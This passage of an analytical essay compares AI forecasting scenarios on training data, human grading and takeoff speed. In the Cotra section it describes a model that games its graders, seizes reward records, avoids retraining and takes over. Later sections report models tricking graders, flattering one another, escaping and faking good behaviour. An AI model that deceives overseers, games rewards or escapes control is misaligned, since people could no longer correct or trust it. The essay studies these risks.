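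An index like Anthropic's could therefore reach 100% while the company spent more on contractors every month. Conversely, a company might stop buying human data because its models made good enough training material, but still need its best researchers to decide what to do next.

In 2026, Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26%, while Mercor's revenue from AI developers also grew fast. AI 2027 describes the same combination in January 2027, when OpenBrain's researchers hand over more of their work to agents and the company pays billions for recordings.

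A company could measure how much it needs its contractors by leaving their latest work out of a training run and seeing how much worse the model performs. It would have to repeat this for each new model, because contractors might add very little in coding and a great deal in a field the models had just begun to learn. It could also track what share of its new training tasks needed a person to write the task, provide an example or grade the result. If that share fell to almost nothing and the models kept improving at long tasks, the contractors would have stopped mattering.

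## Other accounts of fast takeoff and takeover

In AI 2027, people matter to training for as long as they have skills that the models lack. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, described an AI takeover in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). In her story, people matter because they grade the model's work, and their mistakes lead to the takeover.

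Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, was more worried about running out of training text, a problem he discusses in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). The AI Futures Project returned to takeoff in AI 2040, which Scott Alexander describes at length in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The table compares all three accounts on the same questions.

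| | Who supplies the tasks | Who grades the work | What replaces people | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Company engineers and hired workers | People, who sometimes rely on automatic scores | Copies of the trained model | Soon after release, with no fixed date |
| Aschenbrenner | Not specified in his discussion of data | Not specified there either | Automated AI researchers | Plausibly by 2027 |
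| AI 2040, slowed path | Not specified in the announcement | AIs watch other AIs, and people check what they flag | AIs as capable as the best human minds | Mid-2030s |

### Graders who make mistakes

In Cotra's scenario, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do everything a scientist can do at a computer, using a method she calls "human feedback on diverse tasks". Alex first learns to predict what comes next in large collections of text and video, and then to copy what a person would do next at a screen. In a footnote, she suggests taking the examples from screen captures and keystroke logs on employees' laptops, and Meta tried much the same thing nearly four years later.

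Alex then trains with reinforcement learning on maths puzzles, games, programming, questions from people and business decisions. Magma's engineers choose the tasks, and the rewards depend heavily on human judgement. Alex might earn reward for writing a program that runs fast, has few bugs and impresses a reviewer with its style. For chess, the evaluators can use the result of the game. Cotra compares the evaluators to a boss who relies on sales figures but still decides what those figures mean for an employee.

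All this takes a lot of labour, which Cotra treats as something a company can buy. She thinks a team could potentially have trained Alex with the techniques of 2022 if it had a suitable untrained network, enough computing power and the money to hire people to write and evaluate tasks. Unlike OpenBrain's contractors, her hired workers also grade, but she doesn't estimate how many Magma would need or what they would cost. In another footnote, she says the method might fail because nobody can produce datasets and environments that are hard and varied enough. For the story, she explicitly assumes that the method keeps working as the models and tasks grow, and she says she won't defend that assumption.

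Her argument for takeover starts with ordinary grading errors. Suppose Alex has to calculate the length of a night shift from 22:00 to 06:00 on the night the clocks go back. The correct answer is nine hours, but a grader who has forgotten the clock change expects eight and so rewards Alex only for the wrong answer.

Suppose the graders are wrong in this way on 20 of every 1,000 tasks. A model that always answers honestly can earn reward on 980, while a model that works out what the graders expect can earn it on all 1,000. If Magma hires better graders, who are wrong on only two, the honest model can earn reward on 998, still fewer than the other model. The two earn the same reward only if Alex can't find any mistakes to exploit. Cotra calls the dishonest strategy "playing the training game".

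To play the training game, Alex has to know that it is in training and what its graders believe. Cotra expects it to know both, because a model that can automate AI research must understand how companies train models, and every grade Alex receives gives it some information about the grader.

While Alex is still in the lab, it does limited harm by telling people what they want to hear, as some employees do. Then Magma releases at least hundreds of thousands of copies to do research, and their discoveries fund more copies and improve each one. Magma keeps training Alex on the results, such as how efficient its chip designs are and how much money it makes. But Magma's researchers can no longer follow the work in detail, so the grades they give Alex increasingly depend on crude signs like rising profits.

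A model that wants as much reward as possible can now get more by seizing control of whatever records the reward, and keeping people away from it, than by pleasing its graders. Cotra thinks a model with some other goal would probably do the same, because people could otherwise retrain it. Even if Alex had developed a sincere wish to help, it would have had to deceive its graders to score well, so Magma couldn't tell it from an Alex with quite different goals by looking at its behaviour in the lab. If Magma catches a failed takeover attempt and punishes it, Alex may learn to wait for a better chance.

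Much depends on whether training would find the dishonest strategy. Honesty might be simpler to learn, and Alex could pick it up early, before it knows enough to predict its graders. Cotra doesn't find such arguments persuasive. She thinks it is risky to bet that training is powerful enough to produce a world-class scientist but too weak to find a strategy that reliably scores better. That is a reasonable reply, but the two aren't equally easy to learn. Nearly all of the 1,000 tasks reward Alex for being a good scientist, and with the better graders only two reward it for lying. A model could easily become an excellent scientist without learning to lie, at least if the graders' mistakes are rare and have little in common.

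Experiments may not settle the question either, because a model that stops showing a bad behaviour after training may have become honest or may have learned to recognise the tests.

Replacing the human graders with models, as OpenBrain does, wouldn't necessarily help, because Alex could exploit a model's blind spots too. Cotra allows that models almost as capable as Alex might supervise it better than people could, but she doesn't think this is easy to turn into a workable plan. She focuses on human graders because many researchers already agreed that fully automatic rewards were dangerous and were mostly optimistic about human feedback.

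So human input remains important in her story, unlike in *AI 2027*. Magma's people keep grading Alex's work until it takes over, even though they understand less and less of it. Buying more human data helps OpenBrain make a better agent. It also makes Alex better at its job, but no safer unless the extra money eliminates the graders' mistakes.

Cotra often imagines the story taking place in the late 2020s, but she describes it as a simplified scenario, not her main expectation. In 2022 she thought transformative AI could plausibly arrive in 15 to 30 years, and gave it more than a 5% chance of arriving within ten. She also expected the most advanced systems to get much of their training from the real-world experience of earlier models. Customers' real tasks would then supply much of what Magma pays people to write, although someone would still have to judge whether the model had done them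 well.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contains a takeover story that relies much less on graders. Before releasing its model, Sable, a company called Galvanic runs it for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs to work on famous unsolved mathematics problems. A program can check a mathematical proof, so a grader's false beliefs matter little here. The story doesn't depend on such errors, because Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives a model goals that nobody chose or can predict even when every grade is correct, in which case perfect graders wouldn't have saved Magma.

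### What to do when the text runs out

Aschenbrenner considers it "strikingly plausible" that models will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He assumes that computing power will keep growing and algorithms will keep improving, and he adds gains from what he calls "unhobbling", which means letting a model use abilities it already has, for example by giving it tools. But more computing power helps less if a company has no new text to train on.

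In 2024 that problem looked close. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a copy of much of the internet, held about 30 trillion after researchers removed duplicates, and a lot of that was junk. Public code came to only a few trillion. A company can train on the same text more than once, but the research Aschenbrenner cites found that after sixteen passes the benefit quickly falls to nothing.

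These figures allow a rough estimate of how long the text would last. A common rule is that a model's size and its training text should grow in proportion, so the amount of text needed grows with the square root of the computing. Aschenbrenner thinks computing will very likely grow a hundredfold between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, and that close to a thousandfold is plausible. If the same growth is applied to Llama 3, a hundredfold increase requires 150 trillion tokens, or five passes through the 30 trillion. A thousandfold increase requires about 474 trillion, or nearly sixteen passes. The text would therefore last until about the top of his range, but only if all of it were worth training on.

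Around the same time, Epoch estimated that companies would run out of public text between 2026 and 2032, according to Fortune (2024). Its researchers had revised an earlier forecast partly because companies had learned to get more out of the data they had.

Aschenbrenner expects companies to solve the problem, and he explains why by comparing how a language model and a student read a difficult maths textbook. The model skims the book during training, while the student reads a few pages, discusses them with friends, and gets exercises wrong and tries again until the idea makes sense. He sees synthetic data, self-play and RL as ways to let a model study like the student and learn more from each page.

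He also thinks a solution could do more than keep progress going, because models train mostly on poor material such as shopping pages and text written to rank well in search engines. He argues that a company might get a far better model if it used as much computing as GPT-4 needed to train only on excellent reasoning. Like the AI Futures Project, he takes as his precedent AlphaGo, which improved by playing against itself. He calls finding an equivalent for language models a key research problem.

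But Aschenbrenner doesn't explain who would write a model's exercises or check its answers. *The Data Wall is Important*, a forum post, raises a related objection. A chess program can check whether it has won by applying the rules, but a model that predicts text succeeds by guessing what a person wrote. If such a model overestimates how often people say "fiddle dee dee", it will overuse the phrase in its synthetic text, and the next model trained on that text will learn the same mistake. This is a good objection to training on unfiltered synthetic text, but it has less force for the payroll bug, because the model can run the tests to check whether its fix works.

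For long tasks, he speculates that a small amount of RL might teach models to plan and correct their own mistakes, which would be much cheaper than OpenBrain's recordings. He estimates that a model thinking for a few hundred tokens does what he could do in a few minutes, and that one able to think for millions would do several months' work. The models of 2024 lost track or got stuck long before that, but he thinks they already have most of the ability they need. If that were true, OpenBrain would be wasting much of its $4 billion. His main evidence that longer thinking can make up for less training comes from the board game Hex, where a program given about sixteen times as much computing during play could match one with ten times as much training. Because Hex has a clear winner, this result is weak evidence about months of work that nobody can easily score.

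Aschenbrenner writes that the data shortage adds "large error bars either way" to forecasts and that there is a real chance progress stalls, but he gives no probability for a stall. The Centre for Future Generations bases one of its scenarios on that outcome. Aschenbrenner supports his more hopeful view partly with the confidence of people at AI companies, whose results were secret. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's claims about the arrival of human-level AI rest on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

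Since then, companies have changed how they use their computing power. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch estimate that GPT-5 used less of it than the previous model for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some people concluded that making models bigger had stopped working. Others blamed temporary limits, including the time it takes to build datacentres, and Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more computing power for pretraining than GPT-4.5.

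Models kept getting better at long tasks, and RL was a large part of their training. Aschenbrenner was right that companies would find ways to improve models besides collecting more web pages. But RL needs tasks and graders that companies have to pay for, while text from the internet was almost free and didn't need grading.

### A slower path with people still watching

Alexander says *AI 2040* starts on a timeline similar to *AI 2027*'s, heading for a poorly controlled intelligence explosion. To prevent it, the United States and China agree to track down the world's AI chips and move them to datacentres that both can inspect. The same companies keep training models, but only up to a capability limit that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause once AIs are about as capable as the best human minds, and hand certain powers of government to AI only when they are sure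 it is safe, perhaps around 2040.

The plan limits the delay because the agreement might collapse and some chips would stay hidden. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to start its own intelligence explosion.

The AI Futures Project doesn't discuss training data in its announcement of the scenario. Alexander describes limits on chips, datacentres and capabilities, and a participant in a discussion of the project's post pointed out that the plan also tries to slow progress in algorithms. None of these measures limits hiring contractors or building environments, so a company could buy as much human data as it liked, provided the resulting model stayed below the capability ceiling.

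The slower pace would make some human data much more useful. With ten years instead of OpenBrain's few months, a company could record several year-long projects from start to finish. It could also wait to see how its research choices turned out and use the results to check its automatic judges. This technical advantage of slowing down would also help a company build more capable AI, which is presumably one reason the plan needs a ceiling.

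Once the AIs match the best human minds, they can soon do most white-collar jobs, and governments support people with a share of the wealth. People still supervise the AIs. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything an AI does and pass anything suspicious to human monitors, who see only what these watchers notice. If a billion AIs are working and the watchers flag one in a million each day, people have 1,000 cases to examine, which is manageable. If they flag one in ten thousand, there are 100,000.

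Using AIs from rival companies is a sensible way to reduce shared blind spots, since the watcher isn't a copy of the AI it watches. But the plan may partly undo this benefit. In the same discussion, a critic quotes Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal that research ideas be "totally transparent to the public". Companies that can read about one another's methods may well adopt the same ones, and their models could then miss the same things.

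Grading is hardest in alignment research. Alexander writes of AIs doing tens of billions of researcher-years of it. If 100,000 human experts did nothing but check this work for ten years, each would have to cover at least 10,000 years of research per year. He acknowledges that nobody will fully trust the AIs at first, and proposes keeping them locked in secure datacentres and using their early work to make them more trustworthy before relying on them for the rest. People still have to recognise when that early work is good, but the plan gives them several years to do so and is meant to limit the damage if they judge wrongly.

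In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast to a later date, but it moved the forecast earlier in 2026, when Kokotajlo brought forward his median for an automated coder from late 2029. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with him that year, put his median for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028. The default path in *AI 2040* reaches superintelligence in 2030, at least a year after that. The corresponding gap in *AI 2027*, from an AI that beats the best human researchers to superintelligence, is about four months. The comparison is loose because the 2028 date is a forecast and the 2030 date is part of a story.

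Later dates don't necessarily mean that the group has changed its mind about training. The same sequence of recordings, synthetic data and new environments could happen just as quickly, only starting a year or two later. Kokotajlo still rejects the idea of a lasting barrier. He told his interviewers that predictions of deep learning hitting a wall have a terrible record, which is much the same argument Aschenbrenner made about data in 2024. That record is good evidence that companies eventually get past such obstacles, but weaker evidence that they can do so in five months, as OpenBrain does.

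## Scenarios in which training data stay scarce

In romeo's story, AI companies fully automate their coding in January 2033, almost six years after OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. The delay comes mainly from a shortage of training data for long, difficult tasks. He gives little evidence for the shortage. In a list of open questions at the end, he writes that he made "naive, vibes-based guesses" about what limits each kind of training.

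### Customers as a source of data

The story begins with companies using RL to turn their models into products. Some build consumer apps with shopping and adverts, while others sell office agents to businesses. By the first half of 2027, this training needs more data than the companies have. Their customers can supply it in the form of deployment data, which are records of how customers use an AI product, collected for training.

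The records include what users ask for, their tone, and whether they later change the agent's work. A company with 100 times as many users gets 100 times as many records, which improve the product and so attract more users. Many early start-ups still fall behind, but once an app has about 100 million users and leads its field, rivals can hardly catch up. Users can refuse to let a company train on their data, but the switch is three pages into the settings menu and few people look for it.

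A user who asks an agent to fix a payroll bug supplies a real task, a real payroll system and some grading for free. If 1% of 100 million users each let an agent record one forty-hour project a year, the company would get a million recordings, about as many as OpenBrain's $4 billion would buy.

But customers aren't paid reviewers. A user might accept a repair because it looks right, then find out weeks later, when the clocks change, that it still miscounts some shifts. The session record would show only that the user accepted it. People also give an agent tasks they expect it to finish, so if it can work reliably for an hour, most of the records will be of tasks about that long, and the company will learn little about month-long projects. This may be why, in the story, three years of competing for users don't end the shortage of data for long tasks, though romeo doesn't make the connection.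 The companies in his story use most of the records to improve their products and are still working out how to use them to make models more generally intelligent.

In *Big AI*, by Özcan and colleagues, the same competition starts more than a year earlier. As web text runs out in 2025, companies offer consumers deep discounts in exchange for records of their sessions with agents. The records help the biggest companies stay ahead, and by mid-2027 three American firms have about 85% of the world market for advanced AI. In one ending, the European Union tries to restrict how they use training data. The companies threaten to leave Europe, and the EU weakens its rules. If the EU had kept its original rules, the companies would have lost a large source of data, whereas a company that relies on contractors has consent from the people it records.

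### Why coding isn't automated by 2030

By early 2030 in romeo's story, the time horizon on METR's coding tasks has doubled every six months for five years. On an extended version of METR's old task set, the best models have an 80% time horizon of one working month. METR's new task set is much closer to real programming, with more complicated software and less feedback on whether the work is right. On those tasks, the 80% time horizon is only eight hours and doubles every eight months.

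A working month is about 167 hours, or 21 times eight hours. Closing that gap takes about 4.4 doublings, or roughly three years at the story's pace. *AI 2027* considered the same two differences between METR's tasks and real work. Lifland's median estimates for closing them add up to about nine months, and FutureSearch's to just over 29 months. Adding medians gives only a rough total, but romeo's gap is longer than both totals.

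He attributes the slow progress to the difficulty of automating a good feedback signal for long, complex tasks and of producing human data for them cheaply at scale. He also assumes that models don't generalise much beyond the length of the tasks they train on, at least where the work is complex and feedback is poor. OpenBrain's progress in *AI 2027* depends on models generalising further than this.

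Without this carry-over, a company needs new examples at every length. At $100 an hour, 10,000 recordings of eight-hour tasks cost $8 million, and 10,000 recordings of year-long tasks cost $2 billion. The top four companies in the story could easily afford either, because they earn over $1 trillion a year from AI by late 2028. Cost would be a serious obstacle only if models needed far more examples. Ten million year-long recordings would cost $2 trillion and occupy ten million people for a year. The story doesn't include an estimate of how many examples a model needs, so it's hard to judge whether human data would be too expensive.

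In 2030 the agents are like an unlimited supply of entry-level programmers, and they speed up AI research and development by 40%. Experienced engineers still have to check the agents' code, and for sensitive work they often find it quicker to write their own. Later that year, customers pay $2,000 a month for teams of up to 100 agents that can take on a week-long job, but a person has to give them feedback throughout.

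On the realistic tasks, the 80% time horizon grows to three working days by the end of 2030, two weeks by the end of 2031 and four months by October 2032. It then doubles every month until a model can complete year-long tasks 90% of the time. He attributes this faster growth to the trend's own tendency to accelerate and doesn't mention a new source of data or a better grader, so he explains little about how the shortage that held up coding for years ends.

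### Two ways research could continue

The story splits into two branches once coding is automated. For scenario writers, romeo suggests branching at the 30th and 70th percentiles of how fast they expect AI to take over the research, and he presumably chose his own branches this way.

In the fast branch, the leading company's coding model turns out to have the research taste of a typical researcher there, and a month later its successor matches the best researchers. By April 2033, a still better model has helped invent "brain-like" algorithms that are about 1,000 times more data-efficient. If a skill had taken 40,000 recordings of month-long projects to learn, it would now take 40. The company spends about two months working out how to make the new model love humans, then starts training it in July. By the end of the summer, about eight months after coding was automated, the model is far more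 intelligent than humans.

Customers' data matter a great deal until the new algorithms arrive. The first superhuman coder was trained on user data for more than six months. China's spies can obtain the exact code and algorithms, but Chinese companies can't easily repeat the training without the same data. A thousandfold gain in data efficiency would make those data much less valuable.

In the slow branch, companies at first collect records from their deployed agents, filter them and use them to train the next model centrally. They later find a way for each copy of an agent to learn on the job, and they can combine what the copies learn without making the model worse. This makes deployment more useful, but the models still learn only from the work they get to do.

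Research taste takes the AIs longest to learn. In late 2033, theirs is at about the 30th percentile of AI company researchers. It improves as they work at the companies, approaching the 90th percentile in early 2034, and by the end of that year China's models match the best people. China pulls ahead because it can put AI to work in more places. It has five times as many AI researchers for its models to work alongside, and in 2032 it already has 200 million robots to America's 40 million. People remain a useful source of taste for almost two years after AI takes over the coding, compared with about five months in *AI 2027*.

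China reaches superintelligence in June 2035, 29 months after coding was automated. The story's opening summary gives about 18 months "by default". The additional 11 months or so may come from the sabotage between the two countries, which slows both of them.

The branches also start from different levels of research taste, so better algorithms don't fully explain the difference between them. The fast branch's coding model is already as good as a typical researcher, while the slow branch's models are well below that. A commenter on romeo's post questioned whether learning on the job would arrive so suddenly, and found trillions of dollars in revenue more plausible if such learning started working soon and improved gradually. In that case the shortage might ease slowly through the late 2020s, and the story would have no clear branching point in 2033.

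### Data for robots

Training data for robots are also scarce, because there is no large archive of people's hand movements to download. In the original story, AI solves this problem in 2028 by generating realistic video worlds for robots to practise in. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Genie 3 could keep such a world going for a few minutes, at high cost and with unreliable physics. By late 2027, a fictional Genie 6 can do it for hours, cheaply and with very good physics. Robot models catch up with language models in size within about a year.

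In his later note on robots, he finds these sources more plausible than video worlds:

- Programmers build simulations in code, as Waymo did for its self-driving cars, and AI makes the coding faster.
- Companies pay large numbers of people to do physical tasks while wearing cameras and sensors.
- Warehouses full of robots attempt tasks, and AI models that can interpret images judge the results.

These methods closely resemble the ways companies train office agents. The coded simulations are training environments, the people with cameras make recorded demonstrations, and in the warehouses companies do RL with a model as the grader. The revision also makes robot data more expensive. A company that can generate video worlds mostly needs computing power, but for the other methods it may have to employ thousands of people or buy thousands of robots. Outside a simulation, a robot also can't practise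 folding a towel a thousand times faster than real time.

### When AI-built graders fail

In *The Plateau* by Özcan and colleagues, AI companies use most of their chips in 2026 for trial-and-error training with automatic graders, which range from programs that check calculus to scripts that confirm an online order. Coding agents then begin to build the graders themselves, much as Agent-3 builds environments in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's models in *AI 2027* go on to learn research taste this way, but in *The Plateau* the method works very well on narrow tasks and doesn't generalise. Models also learn to trick the graders, and the ones AI builds are often easier to trick than the ones people build.

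Suppose a coding agent writes a script to check whether a shopping agent has ordered black shoes in size 42. If the script only looks for that pair in the order, the shopping agent can pass by ordering every size in the shop. A better script would also count the items. But that fix doesn't help with grading expense reports, where the tricks are different.

Having to build a separate grader for each field would slow a company down but probably wouldn't stop progress. If experts spent ten hours checking each of 10,000 graders at $100 an hour, the work would cost $10 million. Progress would stall only if the graders kept failing after people had checked them, or failed on skills that matter in every field, such as planning.

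In the story, progress also stalls because companies have used up the good text on the internet, synthetic data don't make up for the shortage, and a weak economy makes investors reluctant to pay for bigger datacentres. In early 2027 the leading company tries again, using five times as much computing as any public model and a mixture of text prediction and RL. In one ending, the new agent is only slightly better and AI companies' shares collapse. In the other, it works reliably for much longer at a time. The Centre therefore leaves open whether the data shortage it describes would keep limiting progress.

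The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sorts its five scenarios by how quickly AI improves and how concentrated its development is, so it had to include a slow scenario whether or not the Centre thought one likely. In its background paper, the Centre estimates that growth in computing and better algorithms together increase AI's effective capability 12- to 15-fold each year. It thinks that training data generated by models could help companies overcome a shortage of data, but calls it an open question whether this can sustain progress in the long term.

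### What changes in the faster stories

The table compares four of the Centre's five stories.

| Story | New training data | How grading works out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Plateau* | Synthetic data are costly and ineffective | Models trick the graders, especially AI-built ones | Progress has largely stalled by late 2026 |
| *Big AI* | Customers trade records of their sessions for discounts | Not described | Agents speed up research by 50% but still need oversight |
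| *Diplomacy* | Models write data and worked reasoning for their successors | Models game their tests and learn to deceive | Progress accelerates, then an AI escapes in 2027 and governments step in |
| *Take-off* | Older models' reasoning, paid recordings and customers' failed tasks | Models grade one another and reward flattery | Companies have almost fully automated research by mid-2028 |

The main change from *The Plateau* to *Take-off* is that models become good enough to produce useful training data and judge their own work. Each generation learns from the previous one's reasoning, so it doesn't have to rediscover everything by trial and error. The models' ratings of one another's work are also good enough to train on. Investment also continues because early agents earn high returns.

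Grading remains unreliable in *Take-off*, though. In 2026 the agents describe weak experimental results as "very promising", and AI judges reward them for it. By late 2027 some researchers suspect that the models are only pretending to be well behaved, and in one ending the AIs take over. Özcan and colleagues assume bad grading in both stories, but it stops models from improving only in *The Plateau*. In *Take-off* the models still improve, but bad grading leaves people unable to trust them.

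The outcomes in *The Plateau* and *Take-off* are both possible, depending on how often cheating replaces real work. If an agent reports ten improvements to a training method and exaggerates three, the company can still make progress with the other seven. But if a task is beyond the agent's ability, it can only score by cheating, and more practice will mostly teach it to cheat better. *The Plateau* is therefore more believable for tasks well beyond what models can do, and *Take-off* for tasks they can already sometimes do honestly.

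In *Take-off*, training data stay scarce for a while. In mid-2026, AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic work, but total progress is only 1.5 times as fast because the companies don't have enough computing power for all their experiments. They also lack records of messy real situations, so each bungled pizza order or wrong spreadsheet formula becomes useful training data. In early 2027, they train agents on complete logs of past research to predict which ideas worked. This gives the agents research taste without anyone having to judge new ideas. The logs cover only questions that researchers have already investigated, so the story depends on that taste carrying over to new ones.

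### How the predictions have held up

The stall in *The Plateau* hadn't happened by early October 2026. In a September data insight, Epoch found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The story's investment drought also looks wrong. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026, up 77% from 2025. The story's "late 2026" isn't over, but the slowdown it describes should have been visible well before then.

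The story's account of grading has held up much better. DeepSeek's models build environments, its agents often try to cheat in them, and METR could give only a very wide range for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated so much. Progress continued anyway. Benchmarks have automatic graders too, so the scores may be exaggerated, but customers are also paying much more. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at over $65 billion a year by the end of July.

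The story may also be right that businesses take years to benefit much from AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

romeo published his story in November 2025, so there has been less time for events to contradict it. He expected the combined AI revenue of the top four American companies to approach $100 billion a year in the first half of 2026. The Business Times put OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August, so OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed his figure by then. His guess was about right, or slightly low.

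Time horizons have grown faster than he assumed. METR's January 2026 figures give Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, a 50% horizon of about an hour. If the horizon had doubled every six months, the best model would have reached about four and a half hours by March 2026. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that month and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. He uses the 80% horizon, for which the UK AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months. At that rate, the ten or so doublings he allows between early 2025 and early 2030 would be complete by mid-2028.

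His claim that realistic tasks lag far behind is still open, and it matters more to the story than the speed of METR's trend. OpenAI's report that people intervened in over half of its successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks suggests the gap is real, but doesn't show that closing it would take until the 2030s.

Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would start training on consumers' chats and coding sessions unless they opted out. The policy didn't cover its business customers, who probably have many of the best examples of long professional projects. So a company can have a huge number of users and still not be allowed to train on much of their most valuable work.

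DeepSeek's 2026 model is still the clearest evidence that records of real work are useful. But staff and outside partners volunteered those records, so DeepSeek didn't need 100 million users to get them. DeepSeek also doesn't separate the effect of the records from that of its other improvements to data and environments.

Companies were still buying a lot of human data in 2026. Mercor's revenue grew quickly, and OpenAI asked contractors for files from their old jobs. This suggests that customers' sessions did not provide everything the companies needed. Perhaps customers supply plenty of short, ordinary tasks and contractors supply the difficult ones, which would fit the early part of romeo's story quite well.

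Forecasters still take a slowdown seriously but disagree about how likely it is. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) describes four plausible paths to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes a "Slow Burn" scenario in which AI beats people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. The August 2026 update of appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* puts the chance of a plateau over the next 36 months at 5%.

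## How much the timetable depends on each step

Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* lists the scenario's five research supplements, which cover computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. None covers how much training data OpenBrain needs or how fast the company could get it.

The AI Futures Project also does not count data separately when it breaks down AI progress. It attributes about half of progress to more computing power and about half to better algorithms. "Algorithms" here includes any improvement in training that gets more ability out of the same computing power. If OpenBrain replaces a poor set of payroll tasks with a good one and the next model fixes more bugs, the gain counts as better algorithms, even if the training code stayed the same.

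### Where data enter the forecasts

According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computing it would take to train something like a human brain, then converted expected improvements in algorithms into an equivalent amount of extra computing. Forecasters call the total "effective compute". In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026), Lifland said his group's newer model uses it too. The group multiplies the computing behind the leading AI by a factor that covers more efficient algorithms and more efficient use of data.

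This lets a forecaster extend the total without knowing what caused it. But nobody can use the model to predict what happens to a company with plenty of chips and good researchers but no good training tasks.

The supplements allow for some of the difficulty. The timelines forecast adds months for learning to work without clear feedback, and the takeoff forecast includes a 30% chance that getting from coding to research needs new science. Neither includes an estimate of how long people take to record, write or grade anything.

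The AI R&D progress multiplier covers data work in principle. The AI Futures Project calls it "all-inclusive", so a month that researchers spend waiting for contractors counts. But the estimates of the multiplier may not account for such delays. Lifland's group based them on its own rough calculations and on surveys. Two of the survey questions he recalled were how much a company's best researcher differs from its median one in research taste, and how much slower research would go with a tenth of the computing for experiments. Answers to those two questions wouldn't show how long a company waits for experts.

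The newer model relies more on history, specifically on how much research it has taken to make AI more efficient since the 2010s. People spent those years filtering web text, writing examples and building environments, so their work is already part of the trend. Extending the trend assumes that people will keep doing this work, and that they will do it faster if the trend accelerates.

The group has moved its dates for reasons that have little to do with data. The original timelines model assumed that if AI made researchers twice as fast, software would also improve twice as fast. Lifland told AXRP that this was wrong because research has diminishing returns, so a faster team uses up the easy improvements sooner. This correction is one of the main reasons the newer model gives a later date for automated coding.

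### When some work stays at human speed

A simple formula shows how much a little slow work could matter. Suppose a share h of the work behind a year of normal progress stays at human speed, and the rest runs s times faster. The overall speed-up is

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If s is 50 and nothing stays at human speed, the overall speed-up is 50. It drops to about 34 if 1% stays at human speed, and to about 14.5 if 5% does. Once h exceeds 2%, a fiftyfold speed-up is impossible however fast the rest goes, because the part at human speed alone takes more than a fiftieth of the original time.

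The table applies the formula to OpenBrain's multipliers in 2027. The values of h are illustrations, not estimates of how much data work stays at human speed in a real company.

| Month | Multiplier | Time for a year of normal progress | Most work that can stay at human speed | Speed-up needed elsewhere if 1% stays | Speed-up needed elsewhere if 5% stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4 | 91 days | 25% | 4.1 | 4.8 |
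| June | 10 | 37 days | 10% | 11 | 19 |
| August | 25 | 15 days | 4% | 33 | Impossible |
| September | 50 | 7 days | 2% | 99 | Impossible |

In this formula, h is a share of time, not of labour or money. OpenBrain could employ 20,000 contractors without adding anything to h, as long as the research never has to wait for them. But if the research stops for two weeks while experts check a grader, all two weeks count towards h. OpenBrain would lose about two months of normal progress if this happened in March, and almost two years if it happened in September.

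The formula also assumes that the proportions are fixed and that nothing can replace the people. A real company would look for substitutes as the waiting mattered more. It could check its graders less often, use more computing on each judgement, or use synthetic data instead of recordings. So the formula doesn't rule out September's multiplier, but it shows how complete the substitution has to be. OpenBrain can leave up to a quarter of the work at human speed in March, but less than 2% six months later.

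### Removing one step at a time

The effect of a delay depends on when it happens and whether AI can shorten it. If OpenBrain needs another year of ordinary research, and AI speeds it up as much as the company's other work, the research takes three months in March 2027 and a week in September. But AI can't shorten a year-long recording, whenever the company starts it.

**Recordings.** If OpenBrain had never paid anyone to record long tasks, Agent-2 would still learn from synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The superhuman coder could still arrive in March if skill at shorter tasks carries over to longer ones, as Lifland expects. His intuition is that a model needs fewer new skills to get from a hundred-year task to a five-hundred-year one than from a one-minute task to a five-minute one, because planning and correcting mistakes help at any length. In the original timelines model he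 gave a 45% chance that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially, and in the newer one he gives 90%.

*Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years*, a LessWrong post written soon after the scenario came out, argues the opposite. It says that a model trained on short documents probably couldn't learn to run a project lasting months, just as a model trained only on three-word phrases wouldn't learn to write a coherent 300-word paragraph. The model would need records of the whole workflow, including the drafts, results and feedback that led to the finished product, and almost none are public. According to the post, this shortage could delay AI by a few years or by several decades. The 20,000 people OpenBrain hires might be more than enough or far too few.

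That range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, and models have since improved a lot at longer tasks. But METR's time horizon for an early Claude Mythos Preview is still only at least 16 hours, or about two working days. According to the post, the original forecast expected a superhuman coder to need a horizon of about six months on real-world tasks. That is roughly 1,000 hours, up to six doublings beyond METR's figure. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the progress so far came from paid human work.

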